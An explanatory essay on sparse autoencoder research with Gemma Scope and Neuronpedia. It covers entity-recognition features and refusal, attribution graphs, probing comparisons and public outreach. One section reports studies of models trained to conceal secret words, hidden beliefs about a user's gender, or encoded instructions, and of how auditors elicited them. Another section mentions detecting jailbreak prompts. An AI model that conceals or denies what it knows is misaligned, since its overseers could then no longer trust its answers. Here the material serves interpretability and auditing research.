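A chatbot asked about an obscure person may either reply that it doesn't know or invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that show whether the model recognises a name.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. Then they recorded how often each Gemma Scope residual-stream feature fired on the last token of the names in each group. A feature's score as a detector of unknown names is

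$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature fires. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known names.

To find features that work for any kind of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. For example, a feature that scored 0.6 for every type would rank above one that scored 0.9 for players but 0.3 for songs. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

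The best features came from the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2B model. One fires on known names such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another fires on made-up ones such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features fired more often on these titles and the known-name features less often.

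They then steered the chat models on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2B model refuse almost every question. This feature could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

The steering strengths were 400 to 550, about twice the length of the model's own activations, so these results alone don't show that the model normally uses the features. A second test is more convincing. For every row $\mathbf{w}$ of the weights that write to the residual stream, the researchers removed the part that points along the unknown-name direction $\mathbf{d}$, which has length 1:

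$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

After this change, no part of the model could write to that direction, and refusals fell sharply, so refusal evidently depended on it. Google DeepMind had trained these SAEs on the base model, so chat training probably reused a signal that already existed.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Some attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, while adding the known-name feature increased it. The effects on refusal and attention were weaker in the 9B model.

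Neuronpedia had a small part in this. The researchers used the default-sparsity dictionaries shown on the site, but they chose the features by calculation. In a separate search for signs of uncertainty, they used a statistical test to find a feature in an older Gemma chat model that separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5. Neuronpedia's top examples then helped explain what the feature meant. They included a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a game whose platforms were "TBA".

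The main comparisons were with random features. They show that these particular directions matter, but do not show whether a simpler method, such as subtracting the average activation on known names from the average on unknown ones, would have found equally good ones.

### How to read an attribution graph

By June 2025, Neuronpedia had added Circuit Tracer, a tool that draws an attribution graph for any prompt a visitor types. Anthropic had introduced the method on its own models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme wrote the tool's open-source software. Lin reports that Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope transcoders, was the first model to support graphs on demand, and that a graph takes a few seconds to generate.

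The graph connects the prompt's tokens, the features active on them and the likely next tokens. It also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. If attention is held fixed, the weight of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation times a fixed connection strength between them.

The following graph is invented. The prompt is "The main language of the country containing Lyon is", and the model predicts "French". The table shows how much each source contributes to the feature "say French" and to the final score for the token "French".

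| Source | To the feature "say French" | To the score for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| "France" | 5 | 2 |
| "say a language" | 3 | 1 |
| "say French" | n/a | 6 |
| Everything else, including errors | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

It's easiest to start at the output and work backwards:

1. The score for "French" is 10, and 6 of that comes from "say French".
2. "France" supplies half of the input to "say French". Its total contribution is therefore 2 directly and 3 through "say French", or 5 out of 10.
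3. "Say a language" contributes 1 directly and 1.8 through "say French", or 2.8. The remaining 2.2 comes from everything else.
4. Suppose the strongest arrow into "France" comes from a "Lyon" feature on the token "Lyon". This suggests that the model first works out the country and then names its language.

If the model had simply memorised that Lyon goes with French, there should instead be a strong arrow from "Lyon" straight to "say French".

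Wrong labels wouldn't change the arithmetic, but the hypothesis in step 4 depends on the labels being right. If the "France" feature fires on anything French, including the language, the graph doesn't show that the model identified a country first.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about a graph from Anthropic's research. A model had ended one line with "grab it" and rhymed the next with "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. If that feature had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell planning from improvisation. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the plan by intervening in the model.

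A user could test the Lyon graph the same way, by replacing the "France" feature with one for Spain and checking whether the model answers "Spanish". If it still answers "French", the label or the supposed chain of steps is probably wrong.

Visitors can hover over a feature to see its label or click to see its details. But by default the short "say" labels start at layer 16, so features in earlier layers, where the model is more likely to be identifying Lyon or France, don't have them.

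A graph can also miss a real cause because it holds attention fixed. It shows what the attention heads carried from one token to another, but not why they attended to the first token. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by changing attention, so a standard graph would miss that part of its effect.

Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs when Lin wrote about the tool on June 13. Lin doesn't describe any hypothesis that came from them, so the number is evidence of interest in the tool but not of successful discoveries.

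### Finding what a model has learned to conceal

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of the Gemma 2 9B chat model to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

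In the "smile" version, feature 9936 of the 16K dictionary at layer 32 fired strongly on several tokens of a response that never used the word. If this was typical, the most active features should reveal the secret word. The researchers took the features with the highest average activation over each response, looked up the matching words in a prepared table, and compared the results with those of other methods.

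| Method | Models whose secret it found in at least one of ten tries | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret word is", after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE features, one guess | 35% | 12% |
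| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE features, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The logit lens, an older technique that scores possible next tokens from the activations of an intermediate layer, did at least as well as the SAE and doesn't need a dictionary. Both did much better than direct questions, but giving the hints to another model worked best. Cywiński and colleagues think that method would fail on subtler secrets, and they note that single-word secrets suit the logit lens.

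The study used a Gemma Scope SAE, but its main text doesn't mention Neuronpedia. The second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025), did use the site's labels. It tested three new Taboo models and two Gemma models that assumed the user was male or female but denied knowing the user's gender. A third kind of model, based on Llama, followed an encoded instruction without revealing it.

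A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as an auditor and had to guess each Gemma model's secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for. The researchers gave it one conversation at a time, with or without extra information from inside the model. To choose which features to show it, they used

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the selected tokens and $d_f$ is its density on Neuronpedia. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 20 but fires on 20% of all tokens, while another averages 10 and fires on 0.1%. With natural logarithms, they score 32 and 69, so the rarer feature ranks higher. The auditor then received either the labels of the top features, 50 for Taboo and 200 for gender, or the tokens most similar to their directions.

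On ordinary prompts, information from the SAEs and the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the original Gemma model. This information didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful signal must have come from the secret training.

Tokens helped more than labels did. A token such as "she" is direct evidence of gender, while a label describes something broader and may be wrong. The auditor may also have been too small to use the labels well, since it struggled with long lists and couldn't reliably ignore features that merely described the prompt.

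When the researchers asked the models directly for their secrets, the best methods were again to start the model's answer for it or to have it write the user's next message. Both succeeded over 90% of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction. They need no access to activations, but they depend heavily on wording. In preliminary tests on gender, ten openings succeeded 45% to 88% of the time. On Taboo, almost no method worked for direct questions. A model can refuse such a question without representing the word internally, which leaves little for an SAE to detect.

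An earlier draft reported much better results for SAEs and the logit lens on Taboo. The researchers then realised that training only on secret-related conversations had biased the models' activations towards the secret, so for the final version they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The models in the May study were trained only on the game, so its SAE results may be too high for the same reason.

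### Where ordinary classifiers did better

If features correspond to useful concepts, they should help detect those concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations, mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the raw activations, while others used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

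Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs would improve the results of someone who already had the usual methods. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

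SAEs had seemed more likely to help when data was scarce or unbalanced, so the researchers trained on as few as two examples and varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. SAEs did not improve average performance at any setting. They also did worse than logistic regression, a standard type of probe, when some training answers were wrong.

Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs when using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Using the whole text raised this to 19.6%, which seemed to confirm Anthropic's finding, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. In the follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared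 once they found a strong alternative.

The study also used feature labels to test why SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. Perhaps the SAE probes relied on irrelevant features. For three tasks, OpenAI's o1 ranked eight features by how relevant their labels seemed, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. Scores rose on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, but these gains were much smaller than the loss on the new data.

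In one task, the most relevant feature was itself the problem. Feature 122774, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The label was accurate for English but would mislead anyone who assumed it covered other languages. The researchers had picked this dictionary because Neuronpedia had labels for it, although they generated new labels for the test.

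A Google DeepMind team got a similar result on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the Gemma 2 9B chat model, including those with jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safeguards. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmless prompts also contained dangerous-looking text, for example with a request to rewrite it in capital letters.

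| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | much worse | worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| Several SAE features | nearly perfect | clearly worse than raw activations |

The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Some of the necessary information was missing from the SAEs. On familiar prompts, a probe trained on their reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

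It's hard to say what this implies for SAEs in general. "Harmful intent" may combine many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might have no single feature for it, or the model may have a clear concept that the SAE failed to learn. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which was true, but a detector fails in both cases.

### Faults in datasets

SAEs were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at features that helped distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. Feature 105150 did this fairly well, with a score of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The paper refers readers to Neuronpedia for examples of the feature. The researchers suspected an accidental difference between the two sets and checked how the texts ended. AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space, so a classifier could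 do well without learning anything about writing style.

This case is the closest to ordinary browsing, because the examples on a feature's page were enough to suggest a precise, testable explanation. But the reference to Neuronpedia doesn't show that the researchers first noticed the pattern there.

They also found a feature in a 1-million-feature dictionary that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences where the feature disagreed with a well-known grammar dataset did look ungrammatical, so they suspected errors in the dataset. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with the dataset on 25%. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. The dataset therefore does seem to contain errors, though the models may have overestimated how many.

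Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in their harmful requests. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. After seeing this and other formatting differences, they cleaned up the data. The cleanup probably improved the ordinary probes too, so the comparison understates how much SAEs contributed.

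Kantamneni and colleagues also found both of their dataset faults with logistic regression. For the punctuation pattern, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they had already found the faults with SAEs, and it's easier to find a fault when you know what to look for. They also acknowledge that SAEs have a practical advantage because platforms such as Neuronpedia already provide the labels and examples.

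### Why DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They didn't think their results on harmful requests were enough on their own to justify this, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering (in AxBench) and removing knowledge from models, and there were few successful uses with fair comparisons. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

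Smith and colleagues also noted that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the features that fire don't seem to match clear explanations. They suspected the field had invested too much in SAEs, and they planned to study other subjects, including how models differ from one another and how models reason before answering. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating mysterious failures and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on its main problems.

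Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year anyway. In the announcement, the team said it still hoped the collection would help other researchers and that the newer Gemma 3 models would let them study more complex behaviour. A team can publish trained SAEs for others to use while spending less time on inventing better ones. The release also drew on the disappointing project. Smith and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning base-model SAEs on chat data and had tested a way to suppress features that fire too often, and Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of both.

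### Are SAEs better for discovery?

Peng and colleagues argue that the good and bad results come from different kinds of task. SAEs do poorly when researchers choose a concept first and then try to detect it or steer towards it, but do well when researchers don't know which concept they need. That concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher may understand surprise, for instance, without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

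One of their main examples is a study of headlines, which didn't use Gemma Scope. Researchers trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement and turned their labels into hypotheses. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

The argument has a plausible explanation. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so it can help a detector only by arranging that information more usefully. In discovery, the SAE supplies candidate hypotheses, which researchers can then test without it. A feature that misses half of all surprising headlines would make a bad detector, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis.

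The Gemma studies fit this only partly:

| Case | Did the researchers know the concept beforehand? | Use of Neuronpedia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown names | Yes | chose hosted dictionaries; read one feature's examples | strong effects on refusal, but no main comparison with simpler methods |
| Hidden gender and secret words, October study | Only the kind of secret | labels and densities | labels helped, but other methods worked better |
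| Dataset faults | No | example texts for at least one feature | found real faults, which a simple classifier could also find |
| 113 classification tasks | Yes | chose one dictionary for its labels | SAEs rarely won |
| Harmful requests | Yes | none described for the probes | SAEs lost |

The classification results are what Peng and colleagues would predict, and the dataset faults are good examples of discovery. The results on concealed secrets are harder to explain. The auditor didn't know the secret, so this was also discovery, yet tokens were more useful than feature labels, and writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better still. An unknown concept doesn't give SAEs an advantage if other methods can easily elicit it from the model.

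The study of names doesn't fit neatly either. Ferrando and colleagues chose the contrast between known and unknown names in advance, but they discovered that one feature could cover players, films, cities and songs, and that it affected refusals. Peng and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. Their critics could reply that the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behaviour, involve concepts that researchers already know.

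Browsing also can't turn up a concept that the SAE never learned, and later testing can eliminate wrong candidates but can't add missing ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which they knew all the true features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. That percentage may not apply to Gemma, whose true features are unknown, but it is a reason not to treat an SAE's dictionary as a complete list of possible explanations.

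### Work with Gemma Scope 2

There still seems to be no clear case of a hypothesis that began on a Gemma Scope 2 page. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) comes close to the hosted material. It audits publicly released feature labels across languages, scripts and rewordings, and examines the same kind of problem that Kantamneni and colleagues found with "living room". The audit mainly uses Gemma 3 27B, covering every layer with dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and repeats the main analyses on Gemma 3 1B and 12B. It tests labels that people might use to form hypotheses, rather than a hypothesis that someone formed by browsing.

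*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a way to connect a model's internal representations with its behaviour. Researchers can do that with the downloaded weights alone, so citing Gemma Scope 2 isn't evidence that they browsed the feature pages.

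## Whom did the public browsers reach?

Researchers are the easiest users to trace, because they publish papers and use Neuronpedia's API heavily. Google and Neuronpedia also made a game, a guided demo and an illustrated map for people with no background in the subject. It's much harder to tell how many beginners these reached, because the site publishes counts of graphs and requests, not people.

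### The labelling game

Neuronpedia's first users played a 2023 game in which they wrote explanations of what individual neurons responded to, and language models scored their answers. Lin describes a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop. The hope was to use the results to fine-tune models that could explain neurons accurately.

Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, which means that a typical player did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline, since most of its labels for GPT-2 neurons had scored poorly in OpenAI's own tests.

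A crowd could still have been useful. If three players explain the same neuron independently, and each has an even chance of beating GPT-4, at least one will beat it 87.5% of the time. But choosing the best explanation depends on the score, which can miss important differences. For example, a neuron might fire on "cat" only after a colour. If every "cat" in the test passages follows a colour, the explanation "the word 'cat'" predicts the activations as well as the more precise one.

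Lin closed the game because it served only one part of one research question, and he wanted the site to help researchers with other interests. The game also couldn't have kept up with Gemma Scope. Ten thousand explanations would cover 0.03% of the first collection's 30 million features, and a language model could write that many for about $2 at the price Paulo and colleagues reported.

In November 2026, Neuronpedia returned to neurons on a much larger scale, announcing 8.6 million of them from nine models, along with 1.3 million "Community Explanations". There are 130 times as many explanations as the game's total, so people probably didn't write most of them by hand.

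### A first lesson on Gemma Scope

Google promoted Neuronpedia to both programmers and beginners. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) told developers they could explore features on the site without writing code. Google DeepMind's demo, *Exploring Gemma Scope* (2024), assumes much less knowledge and starts by explaining why anyone would want to look inside a language model.

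The demo's reason is that people grow modern AIs instead of designing them. This is a fair simplification, because engineers design a model's structure and training, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. The demo then introduces the word "interpretability" and the model, Gemma 2 2B. A key to the icons follows. An exclamation mark opens caveats and warnings, and a scientist opens advanced technical details. Visitors who already know what SAEs are can skip the lesson and go straight to the dictionaries.

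This arrangement lets beginners and researchers use the same page, but it also lets them skip the warnings. Someone could steer with a feature, see the expected subject appear and conclude that labels are generally reliable without ever opening a warning.

Even with the December 2025 demo available, McDougall and colleagues send newcomers back to this original lesson because the lesson has more interactive material for beginners. Chanin and colleagues gave the same advice in January 2026. One of the newer demo's suggested next steps is a programming notebook.

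Beginners therefore learn on the older collection, which lacks the training changes that Google DeepMind later made to reduce feature absorption. They can still apply what they learn about reading a page to Gemma 3, but the particular features don't carry over.

### A map of 16,384 features

Hussein and colleagues wrote their October 2025 introduction to SAEs for PAIR, a Google group that publishes interactive articles about machine learning. The introduction gives the example of a model that might use concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature to answer a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. In small exercises, readers click on unlabelled features in an illustrative dataset to see how examples lead to a label, then strengthen a "cats" feature to see how the answer changes.

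A map of real Gemma Scope features follows these simplified examples, with one dot for each feature. Hussein and colleagues drew it with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges items on a flat surface so that similar ones tend to be close together. Colours mark groups of features, and a language model named the groups. Readers can search for a subject or hover over a dot to see its label.

The map gives a beginner a quick impression of how varied a dictionary is, but it is easy to overinterpret. Hussein and colleagues call it a global feature map of the model and invite readers to search it to see whether a feature is present in Gemma Scope. Its 16,384 dots represent about 0.05% of the first collection's features, so failing to find a feature on the map is little evidence that it is missing from the rest of the collection.

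Distances on the map are also unreliable because the map is flat. Two directions of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart, and at most three points on a flat surface can all be that far from one another. A dictionary has thousands of directions, many of them nearly at right angles, so the map has to place some pairs close together and others far apart even when they differ by about the same amount. UMAP is designed mainly to preserve each point's nearest neighbours, so a wide gap between two groups is weak evidence of how different they are. If the positions come from the text of the labels instead of the directions, a wrong label will also put its feature in the wrong place.

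Hussein and colleagues point out that many of the features concern programming, and think this probably reflects the training data. They may be right, but the number of features doesn't show how often they fire. A hundred code features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens fire as often in total as one feature that fires on 1%. Feature splitting could produce those hundred features from a few broader ones. Some labels could also be too narrow. If the top examples for a bracket feature are mostly code, the labelling model may label it a code feature even though it also fires on brackets in ordinary prose.

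The group names add another source of error because a language model wrote them, and the feature labels beneath them were also machine-written. A tidy name on a coloured region can hide faults that would be obvious on the feature pages. Hussein and colleagues do acknowledge that much about SAEs is still unknown.

### Press coverage, videos and students

News coverage reached people who probably would not have looked for a feature browser. MIT Technology Review wrote about Gemma Scope in November 2024, and its article also appeared in German as t3n's *So will Google Deepmind KI-Systemen in den „Kopf“ schauen*. The article compares interpretability to marking a maths test on which the student's answer is right, but the working is unreadable and the student may have relied on an irrelevant pattern. As an example of a wrong result, it mentions that some AI systems claim 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

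Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the magazine that he wanted to look inside a model and see whether it was being deceptive. He also said it should be possible to read a model's thoughts. The article more cautiously describes existing methods as only beginning to shed light on the squiggles, and better control of AI systems as a hope. Nanda was also describing a goal, and DeLeeuw and colleagues' 2025 tests on lying models showed that it was still far off.

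*Making LLMs Explainable*, from the online course provider DeepLearning.AI, is more practical. It explains how to label a feature by hand:

1. Insert the SAE at the right place in Gemma 2.
2. Give the model a prompt.
3. Choose a feature.
4. Note which tokens give it a high value.
5. Write a label based on what those tokens have in common.

This is a good way to form a first guess, but a reader who stopped there would see only text on which the feature fires and would miss the cases where it should fire but doesn't.

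Most of the videos are about attribution graphs, the diagrams that Neuronpedia's Circuit Tracer draws. Lin recommends an episode of the programme *Latent Space* that explains the method at length and includes a demonstration on the site. *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part YouTube series with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, teaches viewers to generate and analyse graphs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the series and a shorter video on steering from a graph.

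The steering example is good teaching because it tests a guess instead of only illustrating it. The prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". The guess is that the model first identifies Texas and then looks for its capital. Three changes test this:

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany, the capital of New York |
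| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Each answer fits the guess. Without "capital", the model names the state, and without "Texas", it names another state's capital. Lin calls the first two results fairly strong evidence but not proof, a more careful conclusion than a beginner is likely to draw from one successful steering demo.

The same post advertised a paid fellowship with Nanda in which many earlier participants had no research experience, so newcomers could also use Neuronpedia to learn how to enter the field. For a while, Neuronpedia turned its newsletters into podcasts with NotebookLM, a Google tool that generates spoken summaries, but it now marks the podcast as deprecated.

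Students used Gemma Scope's public labels and pages. One course project checked the labels of features that fired on animal names, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's study of faulty labels came out of a mentoring programme. These students were already learning to do interpretability research, so their use is weak evidence that the beginner demo taught anyone outside the field.

### What the usage figures count

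On June 13, 2025, Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs and that the API had recently reached a record of 100,000 calls in a day. Both figures are the site's own. Neuronpedia uses no third-party trackers, so probably nobody outside the project has comparable numbers.

The two figures count graphs and API calls, not people. One person can make dozens of graphs in an afternoon and close them without reading any labels. It is even harder to estimate the number of users from API calls, because programs make them. If each of the 427 words in Lin's test of a "starts with Z" feature took one call, 234 tests of that size would account for all the calls on the record day. Lin had also raised the API limits for a few researchers' accounts, so a small group could have made a large share of the calls. The usual daily number of calls was also lower than the record.

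The figures show that people used the site for more than occasional browsing, but not whether visitors came away with a better understanding of language models. Researchers could measure this by asking people to predict which new sentences will activate a feature, before and after using the demo, and comparing their results with those of people who spent the same time reading an ordinary article. They could also test whether the demo makes people trust feature labels too much.

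Li and colleagues' small user study of ConceptViz came closer than any traffic count to showing what users learned, but it measured how participants rated the tool.

Research value needs a different measure, such as how many findings depended on the site and later held up. Counting the papers that mention Neuronpedia would overstate its value, because some only take a dictionary or a link from it. Others use it more substantially. In November 2025, Neuronpedia featured a preprint by Giuseppe Birardi on automatically simplifying attribution graphs. The preprint used the site's own scores to check the simplified graphs, so the site supplied part of the method, but this doesn't show how much harder the work would have been without it.

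### What remains when a demo closes

A public browser is useful only while someone pays to run it. In September 2024, two months after Gemma Scope, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a rival demo from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had trained an SAE on layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model and made it available through an ordinary chat window.

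The demo improved on searching labels by estimating which features had contributed most to a word the model had just written, then letting the user strengthen or weaken them. Goodfire argued that people could understand the technology's strengths and weaknesses only by using it. By February 2026, the company had deprecated both the demo and its API.

Some of Goodfire's later work remained available because the company had released it separately. In January 2025, Goodfire published SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia added pages, labels and live testing for the 70B SAE that November, followed by steering, and still listed it a year later. These SAEs are for different models from the one in the 2024 demo, so someone who wrote down a feature from the demo probably can't look it up in them.

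Neuronpedia's material should be easier to save. Its code is open, and its public data includes the example activations, the labels, and the dictionaries' names and settings. If the site closed, anyone with a copy could put the feature pages back online. Lin counted more than 3 billion stored activations in March 2025, and the collection has since grown to more than 5 terabytes.

Steering, live tests and label search all depend on running models, so a copy of the data wouldn't restore them. The beginner demo would lose much of its value without live steering, even if all its text survived.

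Someone would also have to understand the software well enough to maintain it. When Lin open-sourced the code, he said the biggest risk was that it wasn't documented or organised well enough for others to use. He expected his own team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations in the near term. The project depends on grants, and open code protects it better against a sudden shutdown than against the gradual loss of the people who know how it works.
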